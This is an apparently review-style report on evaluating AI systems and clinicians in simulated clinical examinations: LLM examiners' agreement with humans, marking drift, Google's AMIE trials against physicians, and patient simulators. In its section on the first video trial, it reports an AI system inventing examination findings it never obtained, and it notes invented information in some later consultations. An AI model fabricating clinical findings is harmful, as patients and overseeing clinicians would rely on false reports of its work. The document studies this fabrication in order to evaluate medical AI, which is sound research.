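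That figure covers only the 2021 and 2022 examinations. The kappa was 0.42 for 2019 and 0.56 for 2020. Five other models showed a similar jump, so Shakur and colleagues concluded that the human marking had probably changed. In 2019 the examiners gave full credit to 89% of students, compared with about 70% in each later year. This supports their explanation for 2019 but not for 2020, when the examiners were already stricter but agreement was still poor. The 2021 and 2022 results give a fair estimate of how well GPT-4 matches careful marking, but the school could not have expected 0.88 in every year.

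Agreement on whole checklists varies with the material. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with human examiners on 67 dialogues from 14 stations. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and falls when one marker is harsher or ranks candidates differently. The correlation was 0.41 across all stations and 0.85 at those where the candidate only talked to a patient, with no documents to interpret. Both figures are rough because there were so few dialogues.

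Communication is harder to mark than information gathering. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 92 students in Beijing interview a simulated patient, and compared marks from the language model DeepSeek-V3 with those of ten faculty members. The intraclass correlation between the model's marks and the faculty's was 0.54 for gathering information, which had about 40 checklist items, and 0.29 for communication. The faculty members had marked different students without calibrating beforehand. After accounting for the model's marks and the choice of case, differences between faculty members explained 37% of the remaining variation in total marks and 52% in communication marks.

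The median marks were close, at 93 out of 100 from the model and 94 from the faculty. But an individual student's faculty mark could plausibly be anywhere from five points below the model's to seven above it, which is a wide range given that all the faculty marks were between 84 and 99. The model seems to have been relatively harsh on weaker students, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it was relatively generous to them. The model's lowest total was 77 and the faculty's was 84, and the faculty marks exceeded the model's by more towards the bottom of the range.

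Agreement has been worst on broad judgements of competence. Two studies at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan used six domains, such as clinical reasoning and management, each marked from 1 to 6. In the earlier study, *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 gave 11 students a median total of 30 out of 36, and physicians gave them a median of 24. The intraclass correlation for the total was zero. The physicians watched videos, while GPT-4 had only transcripts and the students' notes, so it had less evidence of poor technique.

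The later study, *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite error. Across 40 transcripts, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave marks 1.5 points per domain lower than those agreed by two clinical educators, and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave marks 1.1 points lower. The models' intraclass correlations with the agreed marks were 0.04 and 0.22. But the correlation between the two educators was only 0.14 before they discussed their marks, and one had marked more than a point higher than the other on average, so no examiner could have agreed closely with both. The agreed marks also clustered near the top of the scale, which makes high correlations harder to reach.

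Models can mark some physical skills from video. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 with human assessors on four procedures performed by students in Turkey. The models gave higher marks on three of them, with the largest gap in knot tying (16.07 against 10.44). For urinary catheterization the averages almost matched, at 26.68 and 27.02, but the marks for individual steps varied considerably, so assessors can give similar totals while disagreeing about what the student did. Agreement was better on visual steps than on audible ones.

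### Consistency and accuracy

Software can mark consistently without marking accurately. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on ten filmed consultations, for which experts had agreed 174 marks on a 28-item communication scale that runs from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o marked every consultation five times, its marks agreed with one another at 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the four models in the study matched the experts' exact mark only 27% to 44% of the time.

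The models' marks were within one point of the expert mark between 67% and 87% of the time. This is weak evidence of good marking, because a marker that gave everybody a 3 would be within one point of every expert mark from 2 to 4, and would also be perfectly consistent. Geathers and colleagues raised exact agreement to as much as 52% by choosing the best prompt for each item, but they chose and tested the prompts on the same ten consultations, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

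Marking a consultation repeatedly, like rerunning a station, does not remove consistent errors. An automated examiner that wrongly gives Mr Reid's candidates credit for "call an ambulance if it gets worse" may do so every time. Human examiners make this kind of mistake too, but 18 different examiners are unlikely to make the same one, whereas a single model that marks all 18 stations could be too lenient throughout the examination.

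### Machine drift

Machine drift is a change in how harshly an automated examiner marks the same standard of performance. One cause is a silent update, in which the developer changes the model but keeps its name. Hirosawa and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Thinking through the ordinary ChatGPT website, where they could not see or set the model's parameters. Anyone repeating the study there could get different marks without knowing why.

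Changes that the examiners make themselves can matter just as much. On the 2021 and 2022 transcripts, Shakur and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for the newer GPT-4o, so an upgrade would have slightly reduced agreement. When they gave GPT-4 only the most relevant passages of each transcript, kappa fell to 0.56. The two Japanese studies suggest that a newer model can turn a lenient examiner into a severe one, although the studies differed in their trainees and in what the examiners saw.

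Leniency towards models of the same family is a bias, not a change over time, but it can look like drift. Suppose a GPT model marks several candidates from other model families and then a GPT candidate. If the examiner gives higher marks to answers that resemble its own, the marks will rise even though neither the examiner nor the standard of care has changed.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had five models act as both students and examiners, which makes it possible to check whether each favours its own answers. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used an examiner from a different developer as a precaution against such bias.

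### Anchor recordings

The same check works for people and software. Examiners keep a fixed set of recordings, called anchors, and mark them again from time to time. For Mr Reid's station, the procedure could be:

1. Collect 16 recordings, from dangerous to excellent, with several near the pass mark. Include at least one candidate who never tells him to call an ambulance and one who tells him to call only if he gets worse.
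2. Have several clinicians mark each recording independently, then discuss their differences and settle on an agreed mark.
3. Ask every examiner, human or automated, to mark the set before the examination. The gap between their marks and the agreed marks measures stringency.
4. Mix the anchors in with new consultations at regular intervals, without labelling them. The gap between an examiner's new marks and their own earlier ones measures drift.
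5. Decide in advance how large a shift will stop the marking, and which consultations the examiners will then mark again.

A larger set of recordings makes it possible to detect smaller shifts. If the change in an examiner's mark from one viewing to the next has a standard deviation of two points, the average change over 16 recordings has a margin of error of about one point (1.96 × 2/√16), which is small enough to detect a shift like the 1.3 points at Keele. Detecting a shift of half a point would take about 64 recordings.

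Human examiners remember recordings, so they need several equivalent sets. An automated examiner can easily mark the whole set before every batch, as long as the anchor recordings stay out of its training data. If a model update made the examiner accept vague advice about ambulances, the change would then show up in its marks before it affected any real candidate.

### Linked panels and adjusted marks

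Large examinations use several panels of examiners, each of which sees different students. Suppose panel A examines school A, panel B examines school B, and both schools average 14 marks. Both panels also mark the same filmed performances, and panel A gives them 12 on average while panel B gives them 14. Panel A is then two points harsher, so school A's students are probably about two points better than school B's.

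*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* describes the Keele group's routine for comparing panels of examiners. Staff film a few candidates at every station. Examiners from each panel mark their live candidates and four of the films for their own station. A statistical model then uses the marks on the shared films to compare the panels and adjust students' scores. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) extended the method to examiners at different sites. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) found in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* that the size of the adjustments depends on how many films each examiner marks and how many examiners take part.

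Adjusting marks for examiner differences can make them less accurate if there is little to correct. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated students whose true performance they knew. When panels at two schools differed greatly in stringency, adjustment removed up to 71% of the error and made the marks of up to 93% of students more accurate. When there was no underlying difference between the schools, adjustment barely helped, or made marks less accurate, because the estimate of the difference contained errors. Schools should therefore measure the gap between panels before deciding whether to adjust.

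The choice of statistical model also affects the pass mark. When Homer (2022) adjusted PLAB 2 scores and grades separately, the average pass mark fell from 46.8% to 43.7%. Homer's 2023 analysis adjusted only the scores, and the pass mark rose by about one percentage point. Homer (2020), in *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, also found a rise of about one point after adjusting the pass marks directly. The three studies drew on much of the same data, so a candidate near the pass mark could pass under one correction and fail under another.

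Adding a constant to an automated examiner's marks is the simplest adjustment, but it corrects only the average. In Hirosawa and colleagues' study, adding 1.5 points to each of GPT-5.2's marks would make their average match the educators', but the correlation between the two rankings would still be only 0.31. Gemini's rankings had a correlation of 0.62 with the educators', so it would be the better candidate for correction.

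### Double marking and frozen versions

Adding a second examiner at each station halves the variation due to stringency, but it is an inefficient use of examiners. With one examiner at each of 18 stations, Homer's figures gave a reliability of 0.68 when stringency counted as error. If a second examiner reduced only the error from stringency, reliability would rise to about 0.70. Spreading the same 36 examiners over 36 stations would raise it to 0.79, because the extra stations also reduce the error from case specificity.

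Double marking makes more sense for recorded AI consultations, which any number of examiners can mark later. The second marker needs to be independent, since two copies of one model will mostly repeat each other's mistakes. Shakur and colleagues compared three models from different developers, which agreed on 89% of transcripts. On those transcripts, kappa with the human examiners was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4 alone. A school could accept the unanimous marks and send the other 11% of transcripts to a clinician. Clinicians should still check some of the unanimous marks, because models from different developers can share a misunderstanding.

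The order of marking also needs planning. If clinicians mark all the doctors' consultations first and all the AI system's afterwards, drift of the size found at Keele would lower the AI's scores by about 6% of the scale. Shuffling the consultations spreads drift over both groups, and having each examiner mark some from each spreads differences in stringency too.

When the marker is software, examiners can go further and freeze it. As with an AI candidate, they need to record the exact configuration, here including the transcription software, and keep it fixed until the examination is over. Gao and colleagues refined their prompt on past records, tested it on 30 others and then froze it. But they used DeepSeek-V3 through its developer's online service, so they depended on the developer not to change the model.

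A model with downloadable weights that runs on the school's own computers cannot change in this way. Shakur and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 70B locally and measured a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4. The small loss in agreement may be worth accepting for a school that needs comparable marks over several years.

Every model version eventually becomes obsolete. Before switching to a new one, examiners should have both versions mark the same anchors and compare the results at each level of performance, since the new version could be more lenient towards dangerous candidates even if the averages match. They should also keep the original recordings so that the new version can mark earlier examinations again. Freezing a model preserves its errors as well as its standards, so clinicians still need to mark a sample of consultations every year. Their marks may also drift, as the Dallas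 examiners' marks probably did between 2019 and 2021, so they should mark the anchors too.

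## Trials of AI against clinicians with patient actors

*ChatGPT outscored human candidates in a virtual objective structured clinical examination* (Li, Kemp and colleagues, Singapore, 2023) was one of the first studies in which a chatbot took an OSCE. The stations covered obstetrics and gynaecology. ChatGPT averaged about 77% and the human candidates about 74%. But ChatGPT answered questions about written cases, with no patient involved, so the study tested it at the "knows how" level of Miller's pyramid.

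Testing whether a chatbot can take a medical history requires an actor who withholds details until asked, and doctors who interview the same actor under the same conditions. Google has run several such trials, most of them with AMIE.

### The first trial, by text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared the AI system AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios, 75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK. Twenty actors, all medical students, residents or nurse practitioners with OSCE experience, played the patients by text chat. Each actor ran the same scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and for at most 20 minutes each time. With this crossover design, a hard case or a generous actor affects both sides equally. Nobody told the actors which candidate was AMIE, and both AMIE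 and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

After each conversation, the candidate listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and wrote a management plan. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a panel of 33, then rated both candidates without knowing which was AMIE.

AMIE's list of diagnoses contained the right one significantly more often than the doctors' lists did, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or all ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The 2024 preprint, which covered 149 scenarios, had reported 28 and 24.

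The two specialist scales without a significant difference measured whether the candidate escalated the case appropriately and whether it avoided inventing information. These are probably the two scales most closely related to safety, and a lead in explaining things clearly does not make up for the lack of a lead on them.

Tu and colleagues also tested why AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors by giving it transcripts of the doctors' conversations. Its diagnoses from these transcripts were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had therefore asked enough questions to reach the right answer, but AMIE made better use of the replies. An automated examiner scored this comparison, though its results broadly matched the specialists' in the main analysis.

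AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, whereas the doctors listed 5.4 on average, and a longer list has more chances to include the right one. This difference can explain part of AMIE's lead when several diagnoses are counted, but not its lead on the first diagnosis.

### Images, return visits and a supervising doctor

Three later trials kept the typed conversation but changed another part of the design. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Park and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) tested AMIE in chats where actors could upload images. Across 105 scenarios, AMIE did better than primary care physicians on 7 of 9 scales for using the images and on 29 of 32 other scales. Images let a trial include conditions that an actor cannot portray, such as a rash. They also make the task easier than a live examination, because someone has already chosen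 what to photograph and taken a steady picture.

The next trial, reported in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2025), tested care after the first appointment. Actors completed 100 scenarios, each with several visits, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult a set of clinical guidelines. At each visit, AMIE or the physician had to adjust the plan to new information, such as whether a treatment had worked. Actors and specialists rated the results, including how well each plan followed the guidelines. The intervals between visits were fixed, so neither AMIE nor the physicians could choose to see a patient sooner.

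A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature* released with the published paper, summarizes the result as AMIE being "non-inferior" to the doctors. In a trial, this normally means that the new treatment or system was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This is a weaker claim than superiority, but it is useful for long-term care, where a doctor's plan is already a sensible standard. The team also wrote RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines drawn from national drug formularies. RxQA tests knowledge and adds nothing to the evidence from the patient actors.

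*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE without the authority to give individual medical advice. The system interviewed the patient, then sent a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan to a primary care physician, who could edit it and made the decision. Across 60 scenarios, the study compared AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of other primary care physicians, all working under the same restriction. AMIE took better histories and wrote better summaries and plans, and its supervised process also led to better decisions.

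This design scores an AI system and its supervisor together, which is closer to how a clinic might use the system. However, the rule against giving advice suited AMIE better than the clinicians, because its developers had built it to interview without advising, while doctors rarely have to withhold their opinion from a patient who asks for it. Nagda and colleagues, who ran the largest video trial, list this study among those that may underestimate physicians.

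### The first video trial

The doctors in all these trials had to type. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues moved the examination to a video call and got a very different result in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026). They tested AI co-clinician, the Google system on which AMIE's video version builds. Physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at Stanford wrote 20 scenarios in which sight or sound mattered, such as a patient with asthma who uses an inhaler badly. Ten residents played the patients, since portraying signs of disease convincingly takes medical knowledge, and scored each consultation immediately afterwards.

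The four candidates in each scenario were AI co-clinician, the same system without the part that plans the consultation, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and one of three senior internists from the two centres. A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios, which made 30 consultations for each candidate and 120 in all.

| Candidate | Total on case-specific rubrics |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 85% |
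| AI co-clinician | 69% |
| GPT-Realtime | 35% |
| AI co-clinician without the planning part | 25% |

AI co-clinician and the doctors both scored 92% on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. It scored well below the doctors on asking about warning signs (67% against 87%) and on physical examination (51% against 73%). In a case of depression, it did not screen properly for self-harm. In a case of myasthenia gravis, which weakens the eye muscles, it told the patient to follow its finger, although it has no body.

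The most worrying fault was what Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". The system sometimes reported examination findings that fitted the likely diagnosis but nobody had obtained, including the results of listening to the patient's body. The impossible requests suggested for the blueprint would test for this directly.

GPT-Realtime's low score is weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general. The model could not take in continuous video, so Shah and colleagues let it request single frames, which they describe as the best approximation available. It was also a general voice model being compared with a system designed for consultations. Google's system scored lower than GPT-Realtime when its planning component was removed, which suggests that much of the 34-point gap came from the supporting software. A fairer comparison would give OpenAI's model a similar planner.

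The ratings of manner were less dependable than the ratings of content. When two residents had played the same case, Shah and colleagues checked whether both ranked the doctors, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.92 for the total rubric score, 0.44 for empathy and −0.06 for dealing with the patient's concerns. The high agreement on the total is not very surprising, since the candidates' scores were so far apart, but it makes the lack of agreement on concerns more striking.

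### The August 2026 video trial

Nagda and colleagues ran a larger trial three months later, with 15 professional actors instead of residents. The candidates in each of the 100 scenarios were AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and one of ten primary care physicians by video. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports 300 consultations in total. A Canadian clinical organization that specializes in OSCEs prepared the scenarios, and US physicians checked them.

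Twenty other primary care physicians, none of whom played patients, marked the candidates from the recordings, transcripts and written conclusions. One evaluator marked all three candidates in a scenario, in random order, so a harsh marker would lower all three scores. The first text trial used three specialists per scenario, which gives steadier marks for each case, but Nagda and colleagues preferred to have doctors judged by peers in the same job.

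| Measure | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication and education | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| **Whole case-specific rubric** | **83%** | **75%** | **68%** |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 90% | 77% |
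| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 97% | 90% |

AMIE by video scored higher than the doctors on every part of the rubric, and each difference was statistically significant. Its lead was also significant for the first diagnosis (P = 0.039), but not for the first three (P = 0.179), where both sides were close to the maximum. AMIE's consultations lasted 8.9 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 for the doctors.

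As in the text trial, AMIE had no clear lead on the measures closest to safety. The evaluators judged that AMIE had escalated appropriately in 91% of cases and the doctors in 83%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.19). They found no invented information in 93% of consultations for both AMIE and the doctors. Relative to doctors, that is an improvement on the problems Shah and colleagues described, but about one consultation in 14 still contained invented information.

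The actors were less impressed with AMIE than the evaluators were. They rated it significantly higher than the doctors on only two of 26 scales, assessing the condition and explaining it. Doctors scored higher on building a partnership (74% against 66%) and on showing interest in the patient as a person (77% against 67%), but neither difference was significant. The paper says that actors preferred physicians for rapport, but the doctors' average was only one point higher (82% against 81%).

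In interviews afterwards, actors described AMIE as thorough, unhurried and consistently kind, but awkward to talk to. Its silences made some of them wonder whether the connection had failed. The evaluators also caught errors of observation, such as AMIE not noticing that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right.

### What typing cost the doctors

Tu and colleagues acknowledged that doctors seldom take a whole history by typing, and that the lack of voice and body language may have been unfair to the clinicians, who had only two practice sessions. They defended the use of typed consultations because people mostly use language models by typing and both sides worked under the same limits. They also noted that AMIE wrote much longer replies, which may have looked like greater care.

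In the pilot for the August trial, an automated examiner marked both sides by text, audio and video. Its marks give some idea of the size of the handicap.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, whole rubric | 56% | 67% | 69% |
| AMIE, whole rubric | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| Doctors, history taking | 58% | 78% | 73% |
| AMIE, history taking | 78% | 78% | 82% |

The doctors scored 11 points higher overall when they could speak instead of type, while AMIE scored one point higher. On history taking, AMIE led by about 20 points by text but had no lead by audio. With only 20 scenarios, each doctor's score by video could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, but the effect of typing on the doctors is large and in the expected direction.

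Typing does not seem to have hurt the doctors' diagnoses. In the pilot, their marks for clinical reasoning were 75% by text, 80% by audio and 76% by video. This fits the experiment in which AMIE reached better diagnoses from the doctors' own transcripts. The early trials are therefore reasonable evidence that AMIE was better at diagnosing from a history, but much weaker evidence that it was better at talking to patients.

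The actors' ratings support the same conclusion. Actors used 26 scales in both the text trial and the August trial. AMIE scored significantly higher than the doctors on 25 of them in the text trial, but on only two in the August trial, where doctors could use their voices. The trials also had different actors, doctors and versions of AMIE, and the August trial had fewer scenarios and so less power to detect small differences, but these changes are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

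### Hidden faces and a synthetic voice

In the August trial the doctors could speak instead of typing, but they were still at a disadvantage. AMIE had no face on the screen, so Nagda and colleagues asked the doctors to turn their cameras off to keep the actors from judging appearance. They accept that this made the consultations less like ordinary ones, in which eye contact and expression help to build trust. One actor said that it was hard to form a connection without seeing a face. The doctors' rapport scores were therefore probably lower than they would be in a normal video call. Since those scores were already level with AMIE's, a trial with cameras on might well find that doctors score higher.

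The cameras were supposed to help with blinding, but AMIE's voice sounded synthetic to both the actors and the evaluators who watched the recordings. This could bias the marks in either direction, since an evaluator might enjoy catching a machine in an error or be impressed that it could conduct an examination at all. Nagda and colleagues did not tell evaluators where each consultation came from, but this prevents bias only if the evaluators could not guess.

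A simple check would be to ask every evaluator to guess whether each consultation was with AMIE or a doctor, and see whether the marks correlate with the guesses. Researchers could also have people read AMIE's replies aloud, or have AMIE and the doctors speak through the same artificial voice, though this would again limit how the doctors communicate.

Using only cases that actors can portray could have favoured either side. It excluded subtle signs such as abnormal eye movements, which AMIE is bad at seeing, but also rashes, which AMIE recognized fairly well in separate tests. The actors were aged 20 to 75, most of them towards the younger end, so the trial is weak evidence about frail patients with several illnesses at once. Tu and colleagues point out that most of the work in primary care is ruling out disease, but only ten scenarios in each of the two big trials involved patients with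 no current disease, which is too few to compare candidates on this skill.

### The marks for examination

AMIE's largest lead over the doctors was on perception and examination, which carry four of the 20 points in Maria Lopez's case. Applying that case's weights to the averages for each part of the rubric gives totals of 82.9% for AMIE and 68.2% for the doctors, which match the published totals. By these weights, perception and examination account for 37% of the gap but only 20% of the points. Without them, AMIE would lead by about 12 percentage points instead of 15.

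Whether those points deserve their weight is debatable. The doctors mostly asked questions and seldom had patients move or press on anything, whereas AMIE systematically had them do so. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the doctors kept to habits from face-to-face practice, where they can examine patients themselves. They also say that nobody yet knows how much these remote manoeuvres contribute to diagnosis.

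The trial's text arm suggests that seeing and hearing the patient contributed little in these cases. AMIE could do neither by text, yet it listed the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, against 91% by video. By text it also scored higher than the doctors for partnering with the patient on a physical examination, at 51% against 39%. The paper explains that a patient's history settles most diagnoses, that a question can often make up for a missed sign, and that the scenarios were not written to be impossible by text. This explanation is fair, but it also means that AMIE earned credit for physical examinations that seldom changed its diagnosis.

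The development process may have contributed too. The team improved AMIE using simulated consultations based on Shah and colleagues' 20 scenarios and their case-specific rubrics, and one of the team's main aims was to make AMIE more active in observation and examination. The 100 scenarios in the trial were new to AMIE, but it had in effect been developed for this style of mark sheet, whereas the doctors prepared with a pilot that familiarized them with the procedure and the screen. McIlroy's students, who changed their behaviour to suit a checklist, had a similar advantage.

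### Ten doctors and all doctors

Nagda and colleagues report an overall score of 68% for the doctors, with a 95% interval from 64% to 72%. They calculated the interval by resampling the scenarios, which treats the results as if 100 different doctors had each seen one patient, although ten doctors saw about ten patients each.

The correction for several questions about one case also works for several consultations by one doctor. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × ρ, where ρ here is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between doctors. If ρ were 0.15, the factor would be 2.35 and the margin of error would grow from about four points to six. If ρ were 0.35, the margin would be about eight points. AMIE's lead of 15 points would probably remain statistically significant after either correction, so the small number of doctors alone is not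 a reason to dismiss the result.

The ten physicians' limited experience matters more. They had finished their training one to nine years earlier, 4.5 years on average. Nagda and colleagues call the group broadly representative of US primary care physicians. That may be true of their degrees and specialties, but it can hardly be true of their experience, since many physicians practise for decades. The evaluators, who averaged 15 years of experience, might have made a stronger comparison group.

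The choice of doctors may have strongly affected the results of the two video trials. The three academic physicians in Shah and colleagues' trial scored 85% overall and 73% on physical examination, while the ten physicians in the August trial scored 68% and 47%. Google's systems scored 69% in the first trial and 83% in the second. The second system was newer and much faster, and some of its gain is surely real. But the average scores of the two groups of licensed physicians differed by 17 points, which is more than AMIE's 15-point lead over the doctors in the August trial.

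Several other things changed between the trials, including the scenarios and the rubrics, so not all 17 points should be attributed to the doctors' ability. The residents who marked the first video trial could also easily have been generous, because they were scoring senior physicians from the same two centres and knew when they were talking to a person.

Shah and colleagues suggest that their physicians' scores may also be too high because doctors tend to do better than usual when they know they are being watched. Studies that sent actors to clinics unannounced have found gaps in care that examinations missed. Doctors in everyday practice might therefore score below both groups, but they can also see their patients' records, order tests and show their faces. The August result supports the claim that AMIE outperformed ten early-career American physicians at faceless video consultations with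 actors. Supporting a claim about physicians in general would require testing many more of them, chosen at random from different kinds of practice, and reporting results for each doctor.

### Who ran the trials, and what would count as a pass

Google developed the systems and paid for both video trials. It used outsiders for important parts of the work, including the actors, the scenario writers and the August evaluators, and randomization protected the comparisons from some kinds of bias. But Google chose the questions, the rubrics, the rules for the doctors and the analysis. Outside doctors had the largest role in the first video trial, in which they wrote the cases and academic physicians served as the human standard, and the physicians outperformed the AI. Two trials are too few to show that outside involvement affected the results, especially since the system improved between them.

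Independent replication is difficult without Google's help. Nagda and colleagues withheld the code, citing the risk of unsupervised medical use, and the recordings, citing the actors' privacy. They said they would work with outside researchers on validation. Sharing the recordings with a few independent examiners, under a confidentiality agreement, would at least allow someone else to mark the consultations.

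None of the trials set a pass mark, so their results show which candidate did better but not whether either was good enough. A score of 83% is hard to interpret because licensed doctors scored 68% on the same mark sheet. This implies either that many of them are unsafe or that the sheet covers more than safe practice requires. In the second case, a system could reach 83% by earning the less important points.

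Shah and colleagues' trial contains an example of each kind of error. In a case of unstable angina, a warning sign of a heart attack, AI co-clinician insisted that the patient go to the emergency department but did not name the tests he would need there, such as an ECG. The team counted this as an incomplete plan. But going to the emergency department is nearly all that matters for a patient at home with chest pain, and a candidate who gave Mr Reid the same advice would avoid the automatic failure. In the depression case, the system omitted one line of questioning, about self-harm, and that omission could lead to a patient's death.

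An average gives these two omissions about the same weight, so researchers should count dangerous errors separately. Nagda and colleagues state that AMIE is not ready for clinical use, and its appropriate escalation rate of 91% supports them. That figure does not show whether the remaining 9% were patients sent to hospital unnecessarily or told to stay at home when seriously ill.

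## Replacing the patient and the examiner with language models

Trials with actors are slow and expensive. Even the August video trial of 300 consultations was far too small to reliably find a mistake that a system makes once in a thousand calls. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, add that actors work at fixed times and places, and that their performances vary with tiredness and mood. A language model can play Alan Reid at any hour, as often as an evaluator likes, and a second model can mark the transcripts. The models are useful substitutes only if the results resemble those obtained with people.

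### How a patient simulator works

A patient simulator starts from a case file, much like an actor's script. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, includes a complete one. Connor Bradley is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer has demanded psychiatric clearance after he sent strange emails to the executives. He says he is "just operating on a higher frequency than them", but he is manic because of prednisone, a steroid he began taking for asthma 14 days ago. The file also contains a trap, because lithium, a common treatment for mania, can build up to toxic levels in someone taking his blood pressure medicines.

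The file sorts Connor's information into three groups:

- He volunteers his work history, the reason for the referral and his irritation.
- He admits to sleeping one or two hours a night and to day trading at 3 a.m. only if the candidate asks directly.
- He mentions when he started the prednisone, and the pressure in his chest, only after the candidate has acknowledged his frustration and explained the medical reason for asking.

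Mr Reid's script hid the sildenafil in the same way. An actor has to judge whether the candidate has met the condition, and in a simulator the language model makes that judgement.

The simulated patient's mood can also change during the interview. Google's simulator calls a language model twice for every reply. The first call assesses how the candidate is handling the conversation and updates two hidden settings. One is mood, such as anxious, frustrated or optimistic. The other is reliability, which determines whether the patient tells the truth, withholds, exaggerates or forgets. The second call writes the reply, using the case file, the conversation so far and the new settings. The patient can therefore deny something to a brusque candidate that they would have admitted to a considerate one. The settings start at random to prevent a system training on the simulator from learning a single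 approach that always works.

Zhang and colleagues divided the work differently in a simulator called EasyMED. One model classifies each question into one of 31 types, a second answers from the case script without adding anything extra, and a third assesses the student afterwards. They wanted to avoid the faults of single-model simulators, which can drift out of character or reveal information the student hasn't asked for.

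To compare EasyMED with people, the team took 58 cases from two training manuals for standardized patients and gave EasyMED the doctors' recorded questions. GPT-4o then scored the replies on eight criteria, including consistency with the case and not volunteering information the doctor hadn't asked for. EasyMED scored 96.98 out of 100, and the human patients scored 97.33.

That is a good result on a fairly easy test. The doctor's questions were fixed in advance, so a vague or odd reply from the simulator could not change the course of the conversation. The test shows that EasyMED can answer a sensible doctor's questions, but it is much weaker evidence of how EasyMED would respond to a candidate who rambles, lectures or asks five things at once, as a chatbot might.

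### How an automated examiner scores a transcript

In the psychiatric study, the examiner was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It read each transcript, the candidate's final diagnosis and treatment plan, and a case-specific answer key with 7 to 12 checklist items. For Connor, these included linking the mania to the prednisone and avoiding lithium. The examiner scored 28 general items in five categories, with management and diagnosis counting most, and the results were combined into a clinical score from 0 to 1.

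It also looked for six serious faults, such as inventing facts or recommending a dangerous drug. Each fault carries a penalty, and only the largest one counts. Leaving aside small deductions for technical errors and very long interviews, the final score is:

**score = ((3 × clinical score − penalty + 5) / 8)²**

A consultation with a clinical score of 0.70 and no serious fault gets a final score of 0.79. If the candidate omitted a critical question, the penalty is 1.5 and the final score falls to 0.49. If it recommended a dangerous drug, the penalty is 3 and the final score falls to 0.26.

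Oddly, these penalties deduct 1.5 points for underestimating the urgency of an emergency, the same as for omitting a critical question and less than the 2 points for inventing a fact. A candidate that both omits the question and underestimates the emergency loses no more points than one that makes only one of these errors. The study also reports some error rates separately, which avoids this problem.

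### MedQA-CS

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models as both candidate and examiner. It adapted 44 practice cases for the clinical skills examination that the United States no longer uses. Each case has four parts: gathering information, choosing physical examinations, closing the consultation and making a diagnosis. In the first part, the candidate reads the notes on the examination room door and the conversation so far, then writes the next question. The examiner awards a point if the question matches one in the answer bank and does not repeat an earlier one.

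Three medical experts marked some of GPT-4's answers so that the team could check the automated examiners against them. The correlations were:

| Part of the case | Among the experts | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4o with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Physical examination | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Closing the consultation | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
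| Diagnosis | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 agreed well with the experts on everything except the closing, in which the candidate explains its conclusions and answers hard questions such as "Am I going to die?" The weakness seems to be GPT-4's, since the three experts agreed closely with one another on the closing and GPT-4o agreed with them fairly well, though Yao and colleagues suggest that this part is more subjective to mark. An older model, GPT-3.5, had correlations between −0.25 and 0.25 and was useless as an examiner.

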